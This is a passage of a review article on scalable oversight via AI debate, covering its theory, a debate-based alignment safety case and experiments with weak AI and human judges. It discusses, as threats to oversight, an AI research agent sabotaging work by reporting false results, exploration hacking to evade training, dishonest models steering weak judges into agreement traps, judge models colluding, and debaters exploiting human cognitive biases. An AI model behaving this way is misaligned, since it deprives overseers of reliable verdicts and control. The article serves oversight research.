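The honest estimator needs more computing power than the prover, though not vastly more if the prover makes few claims per round. In the proof, each extra claim multiplies the limit on the estimator's computation by about eight. The proof uses the true answers to construct the estimator's strategy, so it shows that a good estimator exists, but training would still have to find one without those answers. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one.

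The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error, and the July 2026 revision contains a corrected proof.

### How many human judgements debate needs

Some of the same researchers then asked how little of a debate the judge has to read. For Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, the debaters argue about a calculation made of s elementary operations, each of which combines two bits into one. (A bit is a single 0 or 1.) The proposer writes down every result and the critic points to one mistake. The judge has to read at most

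log₂(s) + 3 bits

For 1,024 operations, that is 13 bits. Ten tell her which operation the critic disputes, and the other three give that operation's two inputs and its result. For a billion operations, she needs about 33. They also proved that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the amount the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. But these results assume all-powerful debaters and a judge who never makes mistakes, so they don't cover obfuscated arguments.

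The debate takes much more work if the critic can't find the flaw. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the critic picks claims at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion. If the prover claims that two thirds of the published papers support its conclusion when most don't, at least a quarter of the papers it cites don't support it, and the critic has at least a 25% chance of picking one of those. If the prover claims just a narrow majority, 50 papers out of 99, a single miscounted paper could reverse it, and the critic might have to check all 50. The critic can object that such an argument is too delicate, and the prover then loses.

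In general, the critic has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false claim at each level of the argument, so a single debate with d levels exposes a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, that minimum is 1 in 1,024. At that rate, it takes about 3,000 debates, each ending in a human judgement, to have a 95% chance of exposing the lie. This is a lot of work for one question, but far less than checking the full argument, which would contain about 9.5 billion final claims with 99 claims at every level.

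This method applies to the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate but has stronger guarantees. It works on each question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The critic doesn't have to know which claims are false, as long as it understands how the conclusion depends on them, so it could know less about the subject than the prover.

Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better if it can only ask people for their judgements and uses no knowledge of how they reach them. If the critic can find the flaw, the judge can decide after reading 13 bits, but a critic who can't find it may need thousands of human judgements. In these models, the critic's skill at finding flaws affects the judge's workload far more than the skill gap between the judge and the debaters does.

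### Learning what the judge will accept

All these results assume that the debaters already know how the judge would decide any step. In training, they have to learn this from her verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies how many wrong answers the debaters give while they learn.

In one constructed case, opposed debaters can keep giving wrong answers half the time, even though each follows a strategy that is optimal for its own goal, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. This challenges the assumption that debaters should always oppose each other. However, the cooperating debaters in this model both want to learn the right answer, and nobody can assume that of an AI system that needs oversight.

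The findings on judge error matter more for a weak judge. Suppose that even the best debaters may make d mistakes before they have learned enough from a judge who never errs. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k × d. In comparable problems where the learner sees the right answers, k wrong labels eventually lead to little more than k mistakes. If 1% of the labels or verdicts are wrong, the error rate of a learner who sees the answers falls to about 1%, while that of the debaters can stay many times higher. These are worst cases, but they show that a judge who is right 99% of the time may not be good enough to train debaters.

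Lechner and colleagues also doubt that the PSPACE result describes the right kind of gap. They expect an AI system's advantage over people to come less from computing power than from what it has learned about the world. Barnes and Christiano similarly worried that an expert may be right because of intuitions built up over thousands of cases but unable to turn them into steps that a layperson can check.

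### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent is somewhat more able than people and might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The argument makes four claims:

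- Training has made the agent good at debate.
- An agent that is good at debate gives right answers in nearly all cases.
- The agent will continue to do so once it is in use.
- Its remaining mistakes can't add up to serious harm.

The gap between judge and debaters mainly affects the second claim, that obfuscated arguments must not win. A judge as able as the debaters couldn't find the hidden flaw either, but she would know, as they do, that the conclusion was false. Human judges' systematic errors also have to stay within limits, and the arguments have to be stable. A model that stands in for human judges has to imitate them accurately and not collude with the agent.

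A judge who sees only the last step also can't notice if a debater defines a term differently in different parts of the argument. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

The other three claims would need support even if the judge were as able as the debaters. Training has to arrive at the best strategies, so the agent must not engage in exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding some strategies so that training never reinforces them. The company has to keep training the agent while using it, because the agent's behaviour could change when its tasks do. The company also has to restrict the agent to work where a few bad actions can't do great damage. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking, and they consider the overall argument weak with the techniques available in 2025.

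## Debate experiments with judges weaker than the debaters

Most debate experiments test a simpler setup than the one the theory describes. Two models, or two people, exchange a few short arguments, and the judge reads them all and picks an answer. These debaters haven't trained to the point where the theory would apply, so the results can't confirm or refute it. But the results do show how much a judge gains from hearing debaters who are more knowledgeable or more capable than it is.

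### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Most of the early experiments created an information gap with QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The judge sees only what the debaters quote from a science-fiction story, and can't work out the answer from general knowledge because the story is fictional.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first experiments in 2022, with people in every role and debates of only one or two turns, and found no significant benefit. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer exchanges and better debaters. Twelve of their 19 participants belonged to a university debate team, and a judge could continue a debate for as long as she wanted, though doing so slightly lowered her score. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after a consultancy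 with an assigned answer. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies.

That advantage disappeared when GPT-4 wrote the arguments, with judges about 80% accurate in both formats. Compared with GPT-4, humans made judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. The judges' mistakes suggest that this difference comes from skill. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater would do less often. After human consultancies, 52% of the wrong verdicts came from the consultant obscuring the evidence, and a better consultant would do this more often.

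Later in 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan reported promising results with models in every role, after training both the debaters and the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then got clear gains from models without such training. Their best model judge was right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% when it saw only the question. It scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between seeing only the question and reading the story. Human judges scored 88%, 78% and 60% in the same three conditions, without access to the story.

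Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were. A debater could write up to 32 versions of each argument and send the one rated most persuasive by a separate model that hadn't read the story. In a tournament between 20 debaters, arguing for the right answer was an advantage, and this advantage grew with the debater's Elo rating, so the judge was more accurate when two copies of a more persuasive debater argued. But the judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

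GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately than GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1 at every level of debater skill, and debate's advantage over consultancy grew with the judge's ability. GPT-3.5-Turbo did markedly worse when a debate ran beyond two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo did about as well.

These results depended on quotations. Software marked the genuine ones so the judge could tell them from invented ones. Judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, but more accurate than in ordinary debates when they kept the quotations and removed the arguments. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from showing the judge parts of the missing text, which can't make up for a judge's lesser ability.

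### When the judge sees the same material

Kenton and colleagues tested gaps in both information and ability, using nine sets of questions. When the judge couldn't see a text, debate again led to more accurate answers than consultancy or the judge answering alone, except that the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better with debate than alone. When the judge and debaters saw the same material, debate still beat consultancy, but most of its advantage over the unaided judge disappeared.

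Gemma 7B did worse after these debates than when it answered alone, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters. Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 did slightly better, but this is weak evidence that debate helped it, because a difference that large would appear about 4% of the time if debate had no effect, and Kenton and colleagues made many such comparisons.

The researchers suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the debates, while Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. They also suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions but gives them little practice at judging debates. If so, training them to judge might bring larger gains.

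The debaters' skill mattered less here than in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. On questions about a hidden text, debaters with higher Elo ratings made the judge somewhat more accurate. A judge who can examine the question for itself relies less on the debaters. When the judge saw everything, the debaters differed little in persuasiveness, and the judge's accuracy hardly depended on which of them argued.

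Average accuracy doesn't show one advantage of debate. Kenton and colleagues looked separately at cases where the stronger model argued for the answer it would have given anyway. In consultancy, its wrong answers convinced judges as easily as its right ones. In debate, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also some more of the right ones. On the questions without a hidden text, these effects roughly cancelled out. A developer who trains on the verdicts should still prefer debate, because fewer of the judges' mistakes are false positives.

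### When both debaters are wrong

If researchers assign the debaters opposite answers, one of which is right, the judge can rely on one debater defending the right answer. Outside an experiment, both debaters may be wrong. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported a study in which models wrote their own solutions to coding and logic problems and then argued for them. The judge, a smaller model from the same family, could accept both solutions, one or neither. In another version, a critic commented on a single solution.

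Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of the 16 comparisons, tied in four and did better in one. In nearly every condition, the judge did at least as well when it saw the solutions without any arguments.

Debate made the judge less accurate by leading it to accept wrong solutions. When GPT-5-nano judged pairs of coding solutions by GPT-5-mini, it accepted 30% of the wrong ones when it saw no arguments, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both solutions were wrong, it judged correctly 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. Compared with showing it the solutions alone, debate changed 21% of its verdicts, about three quarters of them for the worse. Elasky and Nakasako think that two confident debaters who answer each other's objections make it seem that one of them must be right.

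GPT-5-mini solved most of the coding problems, which left little room for debate to help. Debate beat consultancy only on the harder logic puzzles, when a critic examined a single solution and the debaters sent the best of four drafts of each speech. In that setup, debate scored 80% and consultancy 75%. With only one draft of each speech, debate scored 73% and consultancy 78%.

### Three gains and two failures

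Elasky and colleagues published more encouraging results in May 2026. They had dropped the version with two competing solutions, because debaters judged only on their own answers had no reason to engage with each other. They also chose two sets of harder problems, one with 976 problems from programming contests and the other with 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

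The proposer and the critic were copies of the same model, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
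| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

With a simpler judging prompt, the gain in the top row was 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate. The results in the last two rows are indistinguishable from zero, although the experiment could have missed gains of three to five points.

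The gap in solve rates between judge and debater predicts little about how much the judge gains, as the Gemini pairing shows most clearly. Gemini 3 Flash solved only a fifth as many puzzles as its debater but gained 14 points, while Qwen3-4B had a solve rate much closer to its debater's and gained nothing.

#### What the gains measure

The gains are in macro-F1, a score that penalises a judge for leaning towards one verdict. Plain accuracy can hide such a bias. Suppose that 60 of 100 solutions are right and a judge accepts all 100. It is 60% accurate but has caught no errors. The F1 score for a verdict is

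F1 = 2 × correct uses / (2 × correct uses + wrong uses + missed cases)

This judge accepted all 60 right solutions and all 40 wrong ones, so its F1 for the verdict "right" is 120/160, or 0.75. It never used the verdict "wrong", so its F1 for that is 0. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, here 0.375. A judge that accepted 50 of the 60 right solutions and rejected 30 of the 40 wrong ones would have F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.75, and a macro-F1 of 0.79.

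Julian Michael, who had worked on the 2023 human debates, objected that macro-F1 might overstate debate's advantage over consultancy. Judges tend to accept more answers in consultancy, and macro-F1 gives a higher score to a judge who accepts and rejects equally often, even if the judge is guessing. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, random guessing scores 0.50 if the judge accepts half of them, but only about 0.40 if the judge accepts 90%.

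In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal ran two checks on whether the judge's acceptance rates alone could explain debate's advantage. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, random guessing at the observed acceptance rates would have given debate an advantage of about one point, compared with the 14 they found. They also calculated balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judge's accuracy on right solutions and on wrong ones, and is 50% for a judge who guesses at random. In the three successful pairings, debate raised balanced accuracy by 13 to 14 points and plain accuracy by 8 to 11 points.

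#### Fewer false positives

Most of the improvement came from the judge catching more wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, debate cut the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 points compared with consultancy, while the judge rejected correct solutions about as often under both methods. The critic gave the judge something concrete to examine, such as an input on which a program would fail.

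The critic's effect depended on the judge's initial bias. Qwen3.5-35B accepted too many solutions when it saw them without arguments. After it read the critic's opening assessment, its acceptance rate fell by 35 percentage points for wrong solutions and stayed about the same for correct ones. Claude Opus 4.5 initially rejected too many solutions. The critic raised its acceptance rate by 33 points for correct solutions, but also by 8.5 points for wrong ones.

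### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was slightly worse than the judge (gpt-oss) or only 0.7 points better (the smaller Qwen pairing).

The judge also had to check the critic's claims. To measure this, the researchers counted how often the judge had worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict. In the successful pairings, it did so at least 88% of the time in both debate and consultancy. But gpt-oss-20B's rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 67% to 53%. With a critic present, these two judges tended to summarise what it had said.

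The evidence that the critic's lead matters is stronger than the evidence about checking. If a judge copied the critic, its gain over judging alone would equal the critic's lead, so a copying judge would have gained almost nothing in either failed pairing. In the successful pairings, judges that had heard the critic scored within three points of the critic, which copying would also produce.

The count of checks covers only correct verdicts, so it doesn't show what judges did when the critic misled them. Elasky and colleagues later provided some evidence on this. Their judge, Qwen3.5-35B, had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Critics probably go wrong more often on harder problems, which would explain part of the drop. Even so, the researchers think the judge probably accepted much of what the critic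 said without checking it.

Telling a judge to check an answer doesn't ensure that it checks well. Qwen3.5-35B's score in consultancy rose by about 8 points when the researchers removed instructions such as to work through an example and to treat the proposer's defence as biased. When they read debates in which the judge had overruled both the proposer and the critic, they found that it had often invented counterexamples, many of which contained arithmetic mistakes. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict either made no difference or made them worse.

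#### One critique was enough

The later speeches added no measurable benefit. Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with a version in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening assessment. In the successful pairings, the verdicts matched 94–99% of the time. Giving the judge more to read doesn't alone explain the benefit either. On the code problems, adding a second consultant with its own solution made no clear difference to Qwen3.5-35B and made Qwen3-4B worse.

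In the theory of debate, by contrast, the judge benefits because the debaters narrow their disagreement to a single step. The critic in these experiments was free to agree with the proposer, and nothing rewarded it for opposing a solution. Michael said the method sounded more like a grader with some scaffolding than adversarial debate. The results show that a stronger reviewer can help a weaker judge if the reviewer is honest. The experiments didn't test whether the judge would be safe with a reviewer that tried to mislead it.

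#### Less clear results in mathematics

In June 2026 Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems for the two Qwen pairings and gpt-oss, making eight combinations of models and tasks in all. They report that debate beat consultancy in five of the eight, including gpt-oss on mathematics, although the same models had gained nothing on code. The result looks different if the judge sees only the solution, without a consultant's defence of it:

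| Judge's macro-F1 on mathematics | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

All three judges did worse after hearing the consultant. For gpt-oss-20B, debate only avoided that harm, and Qwen3-4B would have done better without any arguments. Compared with seeing the solution alone, debate clearly helped in only three of the eight combinations, by 15 to 19 points, and helped less in a fourth, by 5 points. The three judges in those combinations were Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3.5-35B.

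Elasky and colleagues take this as evidence of a minimum level of ability below which a judge can't use a critic. Gemini 3 Flash can still fit that idea even though it solved so few puzzles, because it was much better at checking solutions than at finding them, with a macro-F1 of 0.72 when it saw only the solution. A judge's solve rate can therefore greatly understate its ability to oversee.

#### Giving the same debates to a stronger judge

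The pairings differ in both debater and judge, and sometimes in the task. Elasky and colleagues ran one experiment that changed only the judge. They replaced Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B as the judge of Qwen3.5-122B's code debates.

In consultancy, the stronger judge had a macro-F1 of 0.805, compared with 0.692 for the weaker judge. After a debate, their scores were almost the same, at 0.837 and 0.833. Debate therefore improved the stronger judge's score by only 3.3 points, compared with 14.0 for the weaker judge. Across both judges and both judging prompts, scores after a full debate stayed between 0.833 and 0.847, which suggests that the critic's ability limited how well the judges could do.

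This comparison is the best direct evidence that debate helps less as the judge's skill approaches the debater's, but it includes only two judges. The two conditions, a better critic and a judge that checks, were either both met or both unmet in each of the five original pairings, so none of them shows what happens when only one is met. Each judge also came from the same model family as its debater, so the two may have shared blind spots.

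### Letting the stronger models settle it

If a weak judge can't decide between two experts, another approach is to have the experts resolve their disagreement first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 620 cases in which two strong models had independently given different answers to an expert-level question and one of the answers was right.

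In the debates, each model defended its own answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the two models tried to find the right answer together. At each turn, they identified the crux, the premise or step they disagreed on, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then gave the verdict.

These judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution, 57.0% after reading explanations that the two models wrote without seeing each other's arguments, and 49.2% after debates. One of the two answers was always right, so the debates did no better on average than random guessing, which would have given 50%.

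The judges contributed little to the improvement. At least 96% of the discussions ended in agreement, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the models' consensus in 605 of 607 cases, so the stronger models effectively decided the question. A judge who knew which model in each pair was generally better and always believed it would have been right 64.6% of the time without any discussion.

Judges' accuracy also differed between the two pairs of models. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, judges were right 67.6% of the time, slightly more often than Kimi alone. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, judges were right only 56.5% of the time, while Claude alone was right in 64.4% of the same cases. GPT-4o readily changed its answer in both directions, and 36% of its changes were from the right answer to the wrong one.

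Jiang and colleagues compared three judges of different strengths, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the stronger models. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate on average for the weakest judge, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the two stronger judges.

This pattern makes sense if the models nearly always reach a consensus. The judge's accuracy then equals the rate at which the models agree on the right answer, whatever her ability. After a debate, her accuracy depends on how often she recognises the better case, which is 50% of the time if she can't follow the arguments and more as her ability rises. If the models agree on the right answer 60% of the time, debate is better only for judges who pick the right side more than 60% of the time.

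A weak judge thus gets better verdicts by leaving most of the decision to the models. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they warn of "agreement traps", where both models settle on a wrong answer. A dishonest model could try to create such a trap, and a judge who accepts nearly every consensus would not catch it.

### Does debate help most at a moderate gap?

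Several of these results fit a pattern in which debate helps most when the skill gap is moderate. A judge far below the debaters can't tell whose claims are right, and one close to their level needs little help. The four judges that Kenton and colleagues tested on shared material roughly follow this pattern. In the code experiments, the gain was about zero for Qwen3-4B, 14 points for Qwen3.5-35B and 3 points for Qwen3.5-122B. Carro and colleagues suggest the same pattern for their October 2026 comparison of human and model judges, but only tentatively, because they did not vary the gap directly.

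A simple model shows what would produce such a curve. Suppose a critic classifies a share c of solutions correctly and the judge alone a share j. The judge adopts the critic's view in a share w of cases and otherwise relies on its own. If how often it does so doesn't depend on whether the critic is right, then

gain = w × (c − j)

If a critic is right 90% of the time, a judge that is right 88% of the time alone and follows the critic in 80% of cases gains 1.6 percentage points in accuracy. A judge that is right 70% of the time alone and follows the critic equally often gains 16 points. A judge that is right 60% of the time alone gains 6 points if it follows the critic in 20% of cases, but 30 if it always follows it, which is more than either of the more accurate judges gains.

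The decline in how much strong judges gain from debate should therefore be real wherever the judge sees all the evidence, because the gain has to shrink as j approaches c. The gain need not shrink when the judge can't read the story, since better reasoning alone can't reveal what it says. That would explain why stronger judges gained more from debate in the experiments by Khan and colleagues.

How very weak judges fare depends more on the format. When debaters have to defend opposite answers, a judge can't defer to both, and one that can't follow the arguments has to guess. This fits Gemma 7B's results and the near-chance verdicts after the debates that Jiang and colleagues ran. When a stronger model is free to say what it believes, a weak judge can defer to it and may gain the most. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* similarly reports a training experiment in which a weakened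 judge benefited more from an extra turn of debate than the standard judge did.

Deferring to the critic is safe only while the critic is honest and competent. If the critic began to mislead the judge and only 30% of its assessments were right, the judge that always copied it would also be right 30% of the time, compared with 60% on its own.

The existing data can't establish the shape of the curve. Qwen3-4B judged a weaker debater than the other two Qwen judges did, so its result isn't fully comparable with theirs. Kenton and colleagues compared judges from different developers, which differ in training as well as ability. And Gemini 3 Flash's large gain despite its low solve rate suggests that the horizontal axis should measure skill at checking answers rather than finding them.

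A better test would give one fixed set of debates to many judges from several model families, ranging from barely better than chance to as skilled as the debaters. Researchers could then plot each judge's gain from debate against how well it classifies the same answers alone. They would need roughly a thousand problems per judge. With 976 code problems, Elasky and colleagues could detect gains of about three points in the gpt-oss pairing, but with about 120 logic puzzles, their margin of error was eight to ten points.

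Repeating the test with stronger and weaker debaters would show whether the skill gap matters or only the judge's own skill. Some critiques should also be deliberately false, because a judge that copies a correct critic scores at least as well as one that checks the critic's claims. Only false critiques can show whether a weak judge is providing any oversight of its own.

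## How human judges err when the arguments are skilled

Most of the judges in those experiments were AI models. Human judges have other weaknesses, such as their prior beliefs and a tendency to trust arguments that sound expert. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell asked social scientists to help study the human side of AI safety, but the main experiments on these weaknesses date from 2025 and 2026.

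### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose five judges decide a question by majority vote, and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

The three terms cover the cases where exactly three, four or five judges are right. With 101 such judges, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But if the five judges all make the same mistakes, they always vote together, and the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as each judge alone. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out this kind of reasoning in 1785, and *When consensus acquits* notes that the standard theory of collective verdicts still assumes independent judges.

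Taking a majority vote among judges can even lower accuracy. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on half of the questions. On the other half, something about the argument misleads most people, and each judge is right only 30% of the time, which makes each judge right 60% of the time overall. A majority of five is right 99% of the time on the first half but only 16% on the second, or 58% overall.

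A debater who discovers what misleads people can use it in every argument. The single judge's accuracy then falls from 60% to 30%, and the jury's falls from 58% to 16%. Debaters can't exploit random errors this way because they can't predict when the errors will occur. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts a similar problem when AI agents do safety research. If developers optimise the agents for work that passes review, the remaining mistakes will mostly be those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

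Asking a judge enough times can remove random error, as *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes, but systematic error needs a separate defence. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the possible causes of systematic error. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, includes biased judgement and people's limited ability to check expert work among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

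### Rhetoric in detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026) tested whether rhetoric can produce a systematic error. Two models argued about who was guilty in a short detective story. One accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most often blamed. Each of 369 participants read one debate, but not the story, and chose between the two suspects, earning a small bonus for a correct choice.

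In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use one of four techniques: anchoring (using early information to frame everything that followed), greater length, logical fallacies such as false dilemmas, or jargon that added nothing. They did this as often for the side accusing the culprit as for the side accusing the innocent suspect.

Compared with debates in which neither side used a technique, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (margin of error 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Switching a technique from one side to the other therefore changed the verdicts by about 17 points. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone because only a fraction of the participants saw each one.

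The researchers had tested each manipulated debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away. The result therefore suggests what a debater could achieve by trying out arguments on models first, as a system rewarded for winning might learn to do. It doesn't measure how much ordinary jargon or long-windedness sways people. The researchers also told their models to use these techniques, and didn't test whether training would produce them.

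The opponents also could not respond to the manipulation, because the researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches and left the other side's rebuttals as replies to the original argument. In a live debate, an opponent could point out the false dilemma or explain the jargon. The experiment shows that people are susceptible to these techniques, but the techniques may work less well against an equally skilled opponent than they did here.

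When asked after their verdict, only 30% of participants correctly identified the side that had used a manipulative technique, and 11% identified the technique. Those who identified the side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but people who had already voted against a side may also have been more willing to call it manipulative.

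Participants were right only about 52% of the time overall. They did much better when the truthful side, which accused the real culprit, spoke first, but speaking order may not be the reason. The experiment used four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier. Participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. This gap may also reflect differences between the stories, because physical evidence may have mattered more in the easier ones.

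The researchers suggest giving judges checklists, which have made verdicts in court more consistent. But greater consistency only shows that the judges' random errors have shrunk. A checklist that rewards detailed arguments could make judges agree more while making all of them easier to mislead.

### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge's existing beliefs could also cause predictable errors, especially if a debater knows those beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. These participants judged the truth of claims about the disease before and after a debate or a consultancy with an assigned answer. GPT-4o made the arguments using scientific sources, and the judges could ask it questions.

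| Judges' accuracy | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The sceptics started out nearly as accurate as the others, so a person's general view of the pandemic did little to predict which claims they would get wrong. For example, someone who rightly believes that masks work may wrongly reject the claim that home-made cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones.

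Among judges with mainstream views, debate's advantage over consultancy came almost entirely from helping them keep right answers. They corrected 43% of their wrong answers after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, but they abandoned only 13% of their right answers after a debate, compared with 36% after a consultancy. The opposing debater evidently gave them reasons to keep right answers they would otherwise have given up. Among the sceptics, the difference between formats could easily be due to chance.

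Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Reporting 50% confidence every time would have earned them 0.25, a better score than they got after consultancies.

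Carro and colleagues based their experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each making three arguments of up to 100 words. After a consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although judges became more confident.

The gain from debate is less impressive because the group started below chance. Random guessing after the debate would still have raised its accuracy to about 50%. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, which is too few to distinguish 57.6% from guessing. Members of a second group read debates before discussing them with others, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began. The two groups together provide better evidence, since 61.3% of their judgments after the debate were right, which is clearly better than chance.

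Confident verdicts were more often right. When judges were at least 85% confident after the debate, they were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments reached that level of confidence. A developer could train only on these verdicts, but it would have to discard most of the judgments, and a quarter of those it kept would still be wrong. The consultancy results also show that a persuader can raise people's confidence without making them more accurate.

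### Why people gained where models often didn't

Carro and colleagues tested AI judges on the same questions, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell by about 6 points. Three other commercial models changed by about 3 points or less. All three small open models got worse, including Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The models' higher starting accuracy may explain much of the difference. Suppose a judge is right a share s of the time before a debate, and the debate makes her abandon a share h of her right answers and correct a share b of her wrong ones. Her accuracy afterwards is

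s(1 − h) + (1 − s)b

In the COVID-19 debates, mainstream judges switched from right answers to wrong ones at a rate (h) of about 0.13, and from wrong answers to right ones at a rate (b) of about 0.43. At those rates, a judge who starts at 48% accuracy rises to 64%, while one who starts at 85% falls to 80%. Debate helps only judges who start below b / (b + h), which is about 77% here. So even if people and models responded to debates in the same way, people who started below that limit would gain accuracy while models that started above it would lose accuracy. Judges who are usually right may also be less likely to abandon their right answers, which would raise the limit.

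Carro and colleagues also lowered the model judges' starting accuracy by instructing half of them to hold a true general belief about the topic and the other half a false one. All five commercial models then started between 50% and 54%. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.1% and GPT-4o to 60.9%. The other three hardly changed, so starting accuracy is only part of the explanation.

Some models kept the beliefs they were assigned. GPT-5.2 judges with a false belief were right 16.7% of the time before the debate and 5.6% afterwards. But a model playing a role is a poor substitute for a person who is sincerely mistaken. The models had instructions to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if they heard strong reasons, so some may have kept playing the role when the debate should have persuaded them.

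The rates above don't explain Gemma's fall in accuracy, since a judge starting at 72% would have improved slightly at those rates. Gemma ended near chance, which suggests that it couldn't identify which debater had the better case.

The judges' prior knowledge probably matters too. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and the commercial models had probably seen most of these facts in training. The participants hadn't, so the gap between them and the debaters was partly one of information. The participants' gains are therefore weak evidence that people could judge a debate whose reasoning they couldn't follow.

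Model judges did about as well as people in the COVID-19 debates. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%, compared with 70.1% for people. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic profiles and COVID-19 views of their human participants, its accuracy rose to 78.5%. Carro and colleagues saw no comparable benefit from giving models beliefs, so the benefit may depend on the topic or the instructions.

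### When the judge knows the system's answer

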